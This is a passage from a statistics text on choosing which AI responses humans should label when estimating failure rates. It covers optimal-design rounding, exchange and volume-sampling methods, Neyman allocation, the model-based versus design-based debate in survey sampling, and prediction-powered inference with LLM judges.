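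Pukelsheim and Rieder show that the loss of efficiency is at most ℓ/n, where ℓ is the number of distinct scores in the design and n is the number of labels. For the A-optimal design with 300 labels at two scores, that limit is 0.7%. The actual loss is often much smaller. For a D-optimal design for a polynomial curve with d coefficients, it is at most 0.135(d/n)², or about 0.14% with five coefficients and 50 labels.

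The same rule is used to divide legislative seats, where it is called John Quincy Adams's method. It never takes labels away from any kind of item when the total rises, so if an auditor gets money for one more label, the new design still uses all the old ones. Alexander Hamilton's method, which keeps the shares as close as possible to the weights, does not guarantee this.

Efficient rounding must give at least one label to every kind with positive weight, as Filová and Harman (2018) point out in *Ascent with Quadratic Assistance for the Construction of Exact Experimental Designs*. A D-optimal design for 20 coefficients can use as many as 211 kinds, too many for 150 labels. With 300 labels, the ℓ/n bound guarantees only 30% efficiency. Rounding also ignores the criterion and cannot add a kind that the fractional design left out. When several fractional designs are equally good, it gives no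 basis for choosing which one to round.

One way to reduce ℓ is to merge similar items before rounding. The software described in *ForLion* (Lin, Huang and Yang, 2026) merges design points that lie close together and then converts the weights to whole numbers. Merging too many points can reduce D-efficiency.

### The dispute over rounding

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether rounding is sound. Yeh and Zhou cite a 2023 book by Jesús López-Fidalgo, according to which George Box never accepted Kiefer's approximate designs. They also quote John and Draper's warning, in a 1975 review, that rounding "may eliminate points with small measure, thereby changing the nature of the design". Efficient rounding avoids that problem, but only by using at least one label on every point, however small its weight.

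Evidence supports the critics of rounding when budgets are small. *Efficiencies of rounded optimal approximate designs for small samples* (Imhof, López-Fidalgo and Wong, 2001) compared rounded designs for polynomial models with the best exact designs. Under some criteria, changing the sample size by one observation changed the rounded design's efficiency by up to 25%. Filová and Harman add that rounding often gives worse designs than search methods that never compute fractional weights.

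The objection matters much less when there are many labels for each kind of item. An auditor with 300 labels and three kinds loses at most 1% by rounding. An auditor who distrusts rounding can still use the fractional optimum as a benchmark and a starting point. Yeh and Zhou themselves start from it and then use simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse design to avoid getting stuck.

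### Searching for whole-number designs

Fedorov's *exchange method* works directly with whole items. It starts with any n items that allow the model to be fitted, then swaps a chosen item for an unchosen one if the swap improves the criterion. It repeats this step until no swap helps.

For D-optimality, each swap is cheap to assess. Let M be the total information matrix of the chosen items and M₋ᵢ the same matrix without item i. Replacing item i with item j multiplies the determinant by

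(1 − fᵢᵀM⁻¹fᵢ)(1 + fⱼᵀM₋ᵢ⁻¹fⱼ)

provided M₋ᵢ is invertible. The first factor is what the auditor loses by dropping item i, and the second is what item j adds. With 300 chosen responses out of 10,000, there are 2.91 million possible swaps at each step.

Exchange is a sensible default when all labels cost the same and the computer can list every candidate. It can stop at a local optimum, so programs usually run it from several starting points. The R package *cvxoptdes* (Chau, Segers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fractional design, first swaps only among items with positive weight, and then considers the rest. For a car-engine test with 20 runs and six coefficients, its design was 99.6% as efficient as the fractional optimum.

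Sometimes there are too many candidates to list. A red team that builds attacks from 20 yes/no options, such as whether to use role-play or a foreign language, has 1,048,576 possible attacks. Pillai, Ponte and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Experiment-Constrained D-Optimal Designs*, instead find the best item to swap in by solving a separate optimisation problem. They also compute an upper bound from the fractional problem, which shows how much the design could still improve at most. In their tests the method outperformed JMP, a commercial statistics program that provides no such bound.

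*Branch and bound* can prove that a design is the best. It splits the problem into two branches, for example sets that include a certain response and sets that don't, and solves the fractional problem for each. If a branch's fractional optimum is worse than a whole-number design already found, no design in that branch can be the best, so the computer discards it. It then splits the remaining branches again. Harman, Bachratá and Filová (2014), in *Heuristic construction of exact experimental designs under multiple resource constraints*, consider this practical for small and medium-sized problems but see no hope of a fast, provably optimal method for large ones.

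In *integer quadratic programming*, Filová and Harman approximate the criterion by a quadratic function near the optimal fractional information matrix, then use a standard solver to find the whole numbers that maximise that function. Unlike rounding, this can select items that had zero weight, and it doesn't depend on which optimal fractional design the auditor started from. A conic version, which uses a different kind of solver, can handle much larger pools.

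The quadratic approach is most useful when the auditor has several constraints, such as a spending limit and a cap for each topic, because the solver can account for them all. But it optimises an approximation, so the auditor should compute the true criterion for the result and compare it with the fractional optimum.

### How volume sampling works

Computer scientists have also looked for fast methods with a guaranteed efficiency for every possible pool. One of these is *proportional volume sampling*, which Nikolov and colleagues use to round A-optimal designs. If the auditor may label the same kind of item repeatedly, it works like this:

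1. Find the optimal fractional weights.
2. Make many copies of each kind of item, in proportion to its weight.
3. Draw n copies together, giving every possible set a probability proportional to the determinant of its information matrix.
4. Count how many copies of each kind are in the set.

Independent draws from the fractional weights could put every label at score 0, making the slope impossible to estimate. Volume sampling never draws such a set because its determinant is zero.

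The straight line shows where the guarantee comes from. With two coefficients,

trace(M⁻¹) = trace(M)/det(M)

Since each set's probability is proportional to det(M), the determinant cancels when we average trace(M⁻¹) over the sets. With enough copies, the result is the average of trace(M) divided by the average of det(M), both taken over ordinary independent draws. Those two averages are n trace(M(ξ)) and n(n − 1) det(M(ξ)), which gives

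average of trace(M⁻¹) = trace(M(ξ)⁻¹)/(n − 1)

With n labels, the fractional optimum is trace(M(ξ)⁻¹)/n, so the sum of the coefficients' variances is on average n/(n − 1) times as large. For d coefficients, the factor is at most n/(n − d + 1). With five coefficients and 50 labels, this limit is 50/46, or about 1.09. No rounding method can guarantee a smaller factor, because in some pools the best whole-number design is itself that much worse than the fractional optimum.

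This guarantee holds on average, so a single draw can be worse. *Experimental Design Using Interlacing Polynomials* (Lau, Wang and Zhou, 2024) achieves the same factor without randomness. Its method chooses one label at a time. For each candidate, it computes a polynomial that summarises the information matrix, averaged over random choices of the remaining labels. Two coefficients of this polynomial give a score for the A-criterion, and at least one candidate always leaves that score no worse. After n steps no random choices remain, so the score equals the A-criterion for the chosen items.

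*On proportional volume sampling for experimental design in general spaces* (Poinas and Bardenet, 2020) extends volume sampling to continuous ranges of candidates and proves a tighter bound for D-optimality. Despite the tighter bound, this general version brought only modest improvements in practical problems. Volume sampling was more useful as one step in a wider search, particularly when the set of allowed items had an irregular shape.

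Items with zero fractional weight in the optimal design have no copies, so the random draw can't select them. The selected items are therefore not a probability sample of the pool.

### Guarantees and their conditions

Singh and Xie gave the first constant-factor guarantee for D-optimality that covers every budget with at least as many labels as coefficients. Their method draws a set of items with probability proportional to the product of the items' fractional weights, and its D-efficiency is at least 1/e, or about 37%, on average. A version without randomness has the same guarantee, which holds whether or not items can repeat. However, 37% is far below what an auditor would normally accept.

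The stronger results depend heavily on allowing repeats. To guarantee 90% D-efficiency with five coefficients, a method that allows repeats needs 40 labels, while one that doesn't needs almost 3,000. The gap reflects what has been proved, and an auditor may well do better in practice.

*Regret minimisation* covers more criteria. In *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) treat rounding as a game between two players. One player looks for combinations of coefficients about which the chosen items give little information, and the other swaps items to add information about those combinations. Once the chosen items give nearly as much information about every combination as the fractional design does, they are close to optimal under A-, D-, V- and G-optimality.

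The method comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum when the number of labels is of order d/ε². The theorem's constants are large, though. It requires at least 5d/ε² labels to guarantee a factor of 1 + 8ε, so with five coefficients and 300 labels the guaranteed factor is about 3.3. The authors did not try to improve these constants, and their experiments used as few as 1.2 labels per coefficient.

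Lau and Zhou (2020), in *A Local Search Framework for Experimental Design*, prove a guarantee for Fedorov's exchange method too. When each item can appear only once, it reaches a D-efficiency of at least (n − d − 1)/n. For A-optimality, it can stop at arbitrarily bad designs, but it works well if some nearly optimal design is *well conditioned*, meaning that the design doesn't give much less information about some combinations of coefficients than about others.

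The table gives the guarantees for an audit with five coefficients and 50 labels.

| Method | Criterion | Can items repeat? | Guaranteed efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume sampling (Nikolov and colleagues) | A | Yes | 92%, on average |
| Interlacing polynomials (Lau and colleagues) | A | Yes | 92% |
| Interlacing polynomials (Lau and colleagues) | D | Yes | 96% |
| Exchange (Lau and Zhou) | D | No | 88% |
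| Product sampling (Singh and Xie) | D | Yes or no | 37% |
| Regret minimisation (Allen-Zhu and colleagues) | A, D, V, G | Yes or no | None below 225 labels |

These percentages are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show which method does best on a typical pool. For a particular audit, comparing the chosen set with the fractional optimum is more informative.

An auditor may also have fewer labels than features, for instance when the features are hundreds of numbers from a language model. M then has no inverse, and none of the guarantees in the table applies. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, makes M invertible by adding a constant λ to its diagonal. *Extensions of the Regret-Minimization Algorithm for Optimal Design* (Chen and Biros, 2025) extends regret minimisation to this case, but its guarantee still needs on the order of d/ε² labels.

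They also tested regret minimisation on three sets of images, using it to choose a few images to label and then training a classifier on those. It beat the competing selection methods in most cases. They cite an earlier system whose accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% with one labelled image per class, depending only on which images people labelled. These results concern classification accuracy, which is closer to predicting individual labels than to estimating a failure rate.

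### Unequal costs

When some labels cost more than others, let a label for item i cost cᵢ, and let the total budget be B. If wᵢ is the share of the money that goes to item i, the auditor buys nᵢ = wᵢB/cᵢ labels for it, and the total information matrix is

Σ nᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ = B Σ wᵢ (fᵢ/√cᵢ)(fᵢ/√cᵢ)ᵀ

This is the standard problem with each item's features divided by the square root of its cost. The weights still add up to one, but each is now an item's share of the budget. The auditor can use the same algorithms and equivalence checks with the rescaled features. For V-optimality, the predictions whose variance is averaged still use the original features.

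Suppose a label in the example pool costs 1 unit at scores 0 and 1 but 4 units at score 2, and the budget is 300 units. For the straight line with constant noise, the D-optimal design spends 140 units at score 0 and 80 at each of the other scores, which buys 140 low-risk, 80 medium-risk and 20 high-risk labels. With equal costs, the medium-risk group got no labels. It now gets 80 because a medium-risk label, though less informative about the slope, costs a quarter as much as a high-risk one.

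These numbers are whole, but usually they aren't, so the auditor has to round them without exceeding the budget. Harman and colleagues explain that ordinary exchange doesn't work well here because the best number of labels is unknown in advance and swapping a cheap item for an expensive one can break the budget.

They illustrate the difficulty with an engineer who tests paint on metal plates. The engineer has 20 plates and 23 units of paint, and each plate gets one or two coats, at one unit per coat. Under D-optimality, the best plan is 11 plates with one coat and six with two. Yet even this small problem has five local optima, so a search that accepts only small improvements could stop at 17 plates with one coat and three with two. Their method adds and removes one item at a time and keeps a list of designs it has already visited, which pushes it towards new ones.

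### Several budgets at once

An audit may have several limits at the same time, such as total spending, the hours of a medical expert and the number of items from any one customer. Each can be written as

Σ aᵣᵢ nᵢ ≤ bᵣ

where aᵣᵢ is the amount of resource r that one label for item i uses, and bᵣ is the amount available. The square-root method no longer solves the problem directly because there is more than one cost to divide by. But the constraints are linear, so the fractional problem remains convex and still gives an upper bound.

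The same form can limit near-duplicates by allowing only one item from each cluster of similar prompts. It can't express a minimum, such as at least 30 labels from low-risk responses. But Harman and colleagues' method lets the auditor fix part of the design in advance, including labels from an earlier audit.

Lau and Zhou's randomised exchange method stays approximately within several budgets at once, even when the groups overlap. Its guarantee applies only when each budget is large compared with the cost of any single item. With five coefficients, each budget must be at least 2,000 times the largest single cost. For a typical audit, integer programming or the search by Harman and colleagues is more practical.

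### Items that people can label only once

Repeating a laboratory experiment gives a new measurement, but labelling the same response again may only produce the same verdict. Allen-Zhu and colleagues make this point about image classification and conclude that each item in a pool should usually be chosen at most once. A second judge can reveal disagreement about a response, but the second verdict doesn't show how other responses with the same features would be judged.

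In the example pool this rarely matters because many responses share each score. The D-optimal design with 300 labels needs 150 high-risk responses, and the pool has 1,000. With 3,000 labels it would need 1,500, so the auditor would have to label all 1,000 and choose the rest from the other groups.

When every response has its own features, the auditor must limit each item's weight to 1/n. The fractional problem is still convex, but the equivalence check changes. A design can still be optimal if an item at its limit has a prediction variance above the usual threshold, because the auditor cannot give that item any more weight.

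Efficient rounding fails in this setting because it gives a whole label to every item with positive weight, and there may be more such items than labels. However, few items need rounding. With d coefficients, there is always an optimal fractional design in which at most d(d + 1)/2 + 1 items have weights strictly between 0 and 1/n. Every other item has weight 1/n and is labeled, or has weight 0 and is left out.

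With five coefficients, at most 16 items are undecided, so at least 285 of the 300 labels are already settled. The auditor has at most 12,870 ways to choose the rest from the undecided items, and a computer can try them all. The best of these may not be the best set overall, but comparing it with the fractional optimum shows the most a longer search could gain. With 20 coefficients, up to 211 items may be undecided, which can leave too many combinations to try, so exchange becomes the practical choice.

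## The case for random sampling: estimating a failure rate without trusting a model

The methods so far use a working model to decide which items people should label. An auditor who only wants to estimate the failure rate doesn't need a model if they draw items at random with known inclusion probabilities.

Jerzy Neyman laid the foundations of this approach in 1934. Before then, some statisticians picked a "balanced" sample by hand, and others drew units at random with equal probabilities (Rao, 2011, *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*). Neyman showed that hand-picked samples can perform badly when the assumptions behind them fail, and that a random sample does not need equal inclusion probabilities. He also proposed large-sample confidence intervals that hold "whatever the unknown properties of the finite population".

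### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson published a general estimator for samples with unequal probabilities. Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of item i, and let Iᵢ be 1 if the draw selects the item and 0 if it doesn't. For a pool of N items, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ Iᵢ yᵢ/πᵢ

Each labelled item counts 1/πᵢ times, so an item with a 2% chance of selection stands for 50 items in the pool. Unlabelled items contribute nothing to the sum.

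The labels yᵢ are fixed, so only Iᵢ is random, and its average over repeated draws is πᵢ. The average of the estimate is therefore

E(p̂) = (1/N) Σ πᵢ yᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

which is the pool's failure rate. The proof makes no assumption about how labels depend on features, but it does need every πᵢ to be positive. The D-optimal design for a straight line gave medium-risk responses no labels. No weighting of the other labels can recover the 60 failures in that group, so the estimate would average 2.6% instead of 3.2%.

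The variance follows from the same indicators. If πᵢⱼ is the chance that the draw selects both i and j, then Iᵢ has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and the covariance of Iᵢ and Iⱼ is πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ. This gives

Var(p̂) = (1/N²) [Σ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ + Σ_{i≠j} yᵢyⱼ(πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢπⱼ)]

Failures with small inclusion probabilities contribute most to the first sum. The second sum matters when the draw tends to select certain items together. For example, an auditor might draw customers with probability proportional to their number of conversations, then read the same number of conversations from each. Every conversation has the same inclusion probability, but two from one customer are much more likely to be drawn together than two from different customers. If a customer's conversations tend to fail together, the variance rises.

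This variance can be estimated from the sample only if every pair of items has a positive chance of being selected together. Taking every 33rd response from a sorted log violates this condition, because neighbouring responses can never both be selected. Valliant (2025), in *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling*, notes that practitioners often analyse such samples as if the list had been in random order.

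Selecting items at random does not protect against differences between the people who label them. Rao recounts that a US Census Bureau study in 1950 found large differences between interviewers' results in small areas, which was partly why the 1960 census used forms that people filled in themselves. In an audit with three annotators, one lenient annotator affects a third of the labels, and more labels from the same three people won't average that out. If the auditor assigns items to annotators at random, they can at least measure the differences. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, the choice of human reader moved the estimated total by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the sampling interval.

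### Neyman allocation

A simple random sample of 300 responses from the example pool gives the failure rate a standard error of 1.02 percentage points. The auditor can do better by drawing separately within each risk score. Let group h hold a share W_h of the pool and receive n_h labels, and let p̂_h be the failure rate among them. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate becomes Σ W_h p̂_h, with variance

Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h

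where S_h is the spread (standard deviation) of the labels in the group, or √(p_h(1 − p_h)) for a true failure rate p_h. This formula leaves out a small reduction for having labelled part of the pool. That reduction doesn't depend on how the auditor divides the labels, and in this example it would lower each standard error by less than 0.02 points.

Assigning 180, 90 and 30 labels to the groups, in proportion to their sizes, gives a standard error of 0.96 points. This improves on simple random sampling because it fixes the mix of risk scores, which would otherwise vary from draw to draw.

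Neyman asked which division of n labels gives the smallest variance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer in one line:

(Σ W_h S_h)² ≤ (Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h)(Σ n_h)

The last factor is n, so the variance cannot be lower than (Σ W_h S_h)²/n. It reaches that limit when n_h is proportional to W_h S_h, the group's size times its spread. Statisticians call this choice of n_h *Neyman allocation*.

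In the example pool, the spreads are 0.099, 0.14 and 0.40. Multiplying them by the groups' shares gives 0.060, 0.042 and 0.040, so the 300 labels divide into 126, 89 and 85. The standard error falls to 0.82 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 463 labels to match it.

The auditor must then weight the labels. High-risk responses make up a far larger share of the sample than of the pool, so the sample will contain about 20 failures on average, an unweighted rate of 6.7%. A low-risk label stands for about 48 responses and a high-risk label for about 12.

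Rounding is easier here than for the designs in the previous section. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that the auditor can start with one label per group and give each further label to the group with the largest value of

(W_h S_h)²/(n_h(n_h + 1))

This value is the reduction in variance from one more label. The resulting allocation is the best whole-number allocation for every budget along the way, and it matches the one given by the Huntington–Hill method of dividing legislative seats.

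If a label in group h costs c_h, the best number of labels n_h is proportional to W_h S_h/√c_h. With the earlier costs of 1 unit at scores 0 and 1 and 4 units at score 2, a budget of 300 units covers 99 labels at score 0, 69 at score 1 and 33 at score 2, and the standard error is 1.05 points.

An allocation that suits one kind of failure may not suit another. Suppose the same 300 labels must also be used to estimate the rate of a privacy problem that affects 3% of low-risk responses and no others. The estimate's standard error would be 0.91 percentage points with the allocation above but 0.76 with proportional allocation. As Rao points out, most large surveys measure many variables, and an audit of several kinds of failure requires the same compromise.

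### Neyman allocation as an optimal design

Neyman allocation is also an optimal design in Kiefer's sense. The working model simply gives each group its own average, with no line or curve connecting them. It can't misstate the groups' average responses because it places no restriction on them. Its information matrix is diagonal, with entries n_h/S_h², and the usual criteria reduce to simple rules:

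- c-optimality for the pool's rate minimises Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h, which gives labels in proportion to size times spread.
- A-optimality minimises Σ S_h²/n_h, which gives labels in proportion to spread alone.
- D-optimality maximises the product of the n_h/S_h². The spreads don't affect which allocation is best, so every group gets the same number.

| How the auditor draws 300 labels | Labels at scores 0, 1, 2 | Standard error of the pool's rate |
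|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 180, 90, 30 | 1.02 points |
| Proportional groups | 180, 90, 30 | 0.96 points |
| Size times spread (Neyman, c-optimal) | 126, 89, 85 | 0.82 points |
| Equal groups (D-optimal) | 100, 100, 100 | 0.83 points |
| Spread alone (A-optimal) | 47, 66, 187 | 1.05 points |

The A-optimal allocation does worse than a simple random sample. It gives equal weight to the failure rates of the smallest and largest groups, so it puts 187 labels on a tenth of the pool. Labelling the same number of items in each group does almost as well as Neyman allocation here, but only because the product of size and spread happens to be similar in all three groups.

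The two approaches differ in how they choose items within a group. Under the model, all low-risk responses are interchangeable, so the auditor could label the first 126 in the log. If the log is in date order and the system got worse over time, that choice would miss the later failures. A random draw within the group gives later responses the same chance of selection as earlier ones, even though the model has no feature for time.

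### The dispute over models in survey sampling

Statisticians disagreed about the role of randomness from the start. According to Valliant, R. A. Fisher responded to Neyman's 1934 paper by arguing that randomisation was good for choosing a sample but not for analysing it. Random sampling still became standard, especially at the US Census Bureau under Morris Hansen. In 1970 Richard Royall called for a return to deliberately chosen samples and model-based prediction, in a paper that Brewer's *The Third Controversy* describes as a reversal of Neyman's.

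In *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, Royall uses a sample of 32 American hospitals to argue that inference depends on a model linking the sampled hospitals to the others. Together the 32 discharged 3.1 patients per bed in a month, so a reasonable prediction for another hospital with 400 beds is 1,240 patients. The estimated total for all hospitals adds such predictions to the observed numbers. If the unsampled hospitals were all in France, nobody would use the American ratio for them, even if a random draw had produced that split.

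Suppose discharges average β times the number of beds x, with variance σ²x. The error of the estimated total then has variance

(N²/n)(1 − n/N)(x̄ x̄ᵣ/x̄ₛ)σ²

where x̄, x̄ᵣ and x̄ₛ are the average numbers of beds in all, unsampled and sampled hospitals. The variance is smallest when the sample consists of the n largest hospitals, so under this model a random draw only wastes precision.

Royall's second argument is that the auditor can see after the draw whether the sample is unbalanced. A simple random sample of 300 from the example pool contains about 30 high-risk responses on average, but 3 or 4% of draws contain at least 40. Samples with exactly 40 have an average failure rate of 3.8% instead of 3.2%. The sample rate is unbiased over all possible draws, but the auditor knows that this draw has too many high-risk responses. Valliant connects this to the *conditionality principle*, which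 holds that an inference should take account of observed quantities whose distribution doesn't depend on anything unknown. The selection of items is one such quantity, because the auditor set its probabilities.

Hansen, Madow and Tepping replied with a simulation in 1983. They drew stratified random samples, with close to the best allocation, from a highly skewed population of the kind found in business surveys. The model they tested was slightly wrong because it left out a small intercept. Rao reports that with samples of 100, the model-based 95% intervals contained the true mean only about 70% of the time, while intervals from a model-assisted method, described below, contained it 94.4% of the time.

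Royall's own formulas explain how a small error can do this. If the true average is α + βx, his estimate of the total has a bias of

Nα(x̄ − x̄ₛ)/x̄ₛ

Good allocations for skewed populations favour large units, so x̄ₛ is well above x̄ and the bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows. A bias of only 1.4 standard errors reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to 70%, and coverage falls further with larger samples because the interval narrows while the bias remains. Rao adds that routine model checks may not detect departures of this size.

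By the same formula, the bias disappears when x̄ₛ equals x̄. Royall and Herson had already proposed such balanced samples in 1973. Also matching the average of x² protects against a quadratic curve, and matching the averages of higher powers protects against higher-degree polynomials. Brewer notes that by then Royall had withdrawn his advice to take the largest units.

Another remedy, which Roderick Little suggested in 1983, is to use only models whose estimates approach the truth under repeated random sampling. A model with a separate average for each group is one example, and it gives the same estimate as ordinary stratified sampling. Rao objects that nobody has found a matching model for some widely used estimators. Little has since kept to his principle, arguing in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* that a model for survey data should include the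 features of the sample design and give good results over repeated samples.

Supporters of random sampling also accepted part of Royall's criticism. Rao describes methods for judging an estimate only against samples that resemble the one drawn, such as those with the same mix of groups. Royall himself reports that even intervals built to withstand model errors can perform very poorly under conditions that are hard to recognise.

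When an audit's risk scores are known, drawing at random within each score resolves most of this disagreement. It fixes the mix of scores in advance, which answers Royall's objection to lopsided draws, and the inclusion probabilities remain known. Models are harder to avoid when the auditor wants a separate failure rate for each of hundreds of customers but has only one or two labels per customer. Rao, who generally favours random sampling, considers models vital in that case.

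### Using a model without relying on it

*Model-assisted estimation* uses a model to make predictions and the random sample to correct them. If gᵢ is the prediction for item i, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/N) Σ Iᵢ(yᵢ − gᵢ)/πᵢ

where both sums run over the whole pool. The first term is the average prediction, and the second is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average prediction error. If the auditor fixed the predictions before drawing the sample, the second term is correct on average for any predictions at all, so the whole estimate is unbiased.

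The variance formula is the same as before, with the prediction error yᵢ − gᵢ in place of yᵢ. The interval is narrow when the predictions are good and wider when they are bad, but bad predictions do not bias the estimate.

A wrong model may give nearly as precise an estimate as a correct one, as it does in the example pool. The best straight line is wrong at every score, yet using it to assist a simple random sample of 300 lowers the standard error from 1.02 to 0.98 points. Using the true rate for each score would have lowered it to 0.96, so the misfit adds 0.02 points to the standard error.

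In practice the auditor usually fits the model to the same labels. The usual version, the *generalised regression estimator*, adjusts the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for any difference between the sample's mix of features and the pool's:

p̂ + b̂ᵀ(x̄ − x̂)

Here b̂ is the vector of fitted coefficients, x̄ is the pool's average features, and x̂ is the sample's weighted estimate of x̄. If the sample has too many high-risk responses, the correction lowers the estimated failure rate. Fitting b̂ to the same labels introduces a small bias, which vanishes as the sample grows.

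However, confidence intervals are guaranteed to remain valid under a wrong model only in large samples. Rao describes a study in which the true relation was quadratic, the features were highly skewed and the estimator used a straight line. The intervals performed poorly even in fairly large samples because the prediction errors were still skewed. Adding a quadratic term fixed the problem. Checking the model is therefore still worthwhile, because a closer fit can make the intervals more reliable as well as narrower.

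More flexible models reduce the misfit, so some statisticians see less need for the correction. Zheng and Little found that smooth curves used purely for prediction generally beat the linear regression estimator, but they did not compare these curves with a model-assisted version. Breidt, Claeskens and Opsomer made that comparison, and in their simulations the model-assisted version was sometimes much better and never worse.

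### Prediction-powered inference

An LLM judge can replace the regression as the source of predictions. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) averages the judge's verdicts over a large set of items and corrects the average with a small set of human labels. With a uniform sample, PPI is the model-assisted formula above, with gᵢ as the judge's verdict. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) stresses that a worse judge widens the intervals but leaves them valid.

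Suppose a judge flags 240 of the example pool's 320 failures and wrongly flags 200 other responses. Its flags give an estimated failure rate of 4.4%. In a random sample of 300, humans will find on average 2.4 failures that the judge missed and 6 false alarms. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate by an average of 1.2 points, to the correct 3.2%. The standard error is 0.96 points, only slightly below the 1.02 points from human labels alone.

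A tuned version called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

p̂ = ȳ + λ(ḡ_pool − ḡ_sample)

where ȳ is the average human label in the sample, and the other two averages are of the judge's verdicts. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. For a large pool the best λ is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's. For this judge it is 0.54, and the standard error falls to 0.79 points.

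Tuning also limits how much a useless judge can increase the standard error. If the judge flipped a coin for every response, ordinary PPI would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be about 3.1 points. The best λ would be zero, which gives the same 1.02-point standard error as using human labels alone.

These guarantees assume that nobody trained the judge on the labels used to correct it. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, eight sets of machine predictions gave totals between $12.5 billion and $15.0 billion. After correction with human labels, the totals differed by at most $0.4 billion.

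The gains from a judge and from grouping items overlap, because grouping items by a judge's verdicts already uses most of the information the judge provides. In the same study, the predictions would have cut the variance of an estimate from a simple random sample of texts by a factor of 7. But the researchers had already grouped the texts by the machines' votes, and within those groups the predictions narrowed the interval by only 3%.

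### Choosing labelling probabilities

*Active statistical inference* gives each item its own labelling probability, which is higher where the judge is more likely to be wrong. Let uᵢ be the expected squared difference between the human and judge labels for item i. With independent draws, the part of the variance that the auditor can control is proportional to Σ uᵢ/πᵢ. The argument behind Neyman allocation then gives the best probabilities as

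πᵢ proportional to √uᵢ

An item with an expected squared error of 0.25 is five times as likely to get a human label as one with 0.01. The auditor has to guess uᵢ, perhaps from the judge's stated confidence. Merad and colleagues point out that a bad guess makes the estimate less precise but not invalid, because the estimator uses the actual sampling probabilities.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, add the cost of the judge. They derive how many items to collect as well as which ones need a human. If every item has the same labelling probability, the best value is

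√( (c_g/c_h) × MSE/(V − MSE) )

where c_g and c_h are the costs of a judge's verdict and a human label, V is the variance of the human labels, and MSE is the judge's mean squared error. If the MSE is at least c_h/(c_h + c_g) times V, the auditor should have humans label everything.

Rare failures make that threshold hard to meet. At a failure rate of 3.2%, V is only 0.031, so a judge that costs a hundredth as much as a human must be wrong on less than 3.1% of responses to be worth using without tuning. A judge that passed every response would be wrong on only 3.2%. A judge with a 1% error rate is far more useful. With such a judge and money for 300 human labels, the auditor should draw about 3,800 responses, have the judge assess them all and send 262 to people, which would give a standard error of about 0.66 points.

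When the probabilities can differ between items, Angelopoulos and colleagues also cap them at 1, so items on which the judge is very uncertain always go to a human. The rest follow the square-root rule. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) applies the rule across separate tasks. The number of labels each task gets is proportional to √(wA/c), where w is the task's importance, c is its cost per label and A is the variance left after the tuned judge correction.

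An auditor may also want several estimates from one set of labels. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* estimates a ranking score for each model on a leaderboard and chooses labelling probabilities that make the confidence intervals as narrow as the budget allows. Let πᵢ be the probability of labelling item i, and let aᵢ be the expected squared effect of that item's prediction error, summed over all the estimates. The A-optimality criterion depends on the probabilities through Σ aᵢ/πᵢ, so minimizing it makes πᵢ proportional to √aᵢ.

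For the straight line in the example pool, the estimates are the intercept and slope of the best line through all 10,000 responses. Here

aᵢ = uᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀM⁻²f(xᵢ)

up to a constant, where uᵢ is the expected squared gap between the label and the line, and M is the pool's average information matrix. The 300 labels then divide into about 113 low-risk, 52 medium-risk and 135 high-risk responses. The fixed A-optimal design skipped the medium group because it assumed that the line was correct. Random A-optimal sampling includes that group because its responses help determine which line fits the pool best. With weights of 1/πᵢ, the fitted slope approaches the pool's own value of 6.7 points even though the true rates are curved.

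### Very unequal weights

Sampling with unequal probabilities can make the estimate worse when those probabilities are based on overconfident predictions. Suppose a judge gives each of the 9,000 low- and medium-risk responses a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure, and each high-risk response the correct 20%. Neyman allocation based on those figures assigns 20 labels to the 9,000 responses and 280 to the other 1,000.

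In fact 120 of the 9,000 are failures, and the 20 labels have a 76% chance of including none of them. In that case the estimate is near 2%, with a reported standard error of about 0.24 points, so the usual interval excludes the true 3.2%. A single failure among the 20 labels would add 4.5 points to the estimate. The estimate is still unbiased, but its true standard error is 2.3 points, more than twice that of a simple random sample.

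Setting a minimum inclusion probability for every item reduces the risk. If the auditor divides half the labels in proportion to group size and half by the judge's figures, the two groups get 145 and 155 labels, and the standard error drops to 0.92 points. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Neyman allocation did worse than sampling in proportion to dollars when the predictor was badly calibrated. Setting a minimum improved interval coverage and reduced that loss but did not eliminate it.

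Zhou and colleagues found a related problem in tests that stop as soon as the evidence is conclusive. Neyman allocation rarely labels the prompts on which the judge is confident, so one contrary label could change the estimate a lot, and the test must allow for that possibility. Neyman allocation even needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their alternative gives each prompt a minimum chance of being labelled, in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. Mixing in some uniform sampling also sets a minimum, but it is the same for every prompt, however far the outcome could fall.

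### Spreads that the auditor has to estimate

Neyman allocation needs the spread within each group, which the auditor usually estimates from a pilot. As before, a pilot of 20 labels per group may well find no failures in the low- and medium-risk groups. Their estimated spreads are then zero, and if the auditor applies the formula without adjustment, the other 240 labels all go to the high-risk group. The final estimate would again be near 2%, with a misleadingly small standard error.

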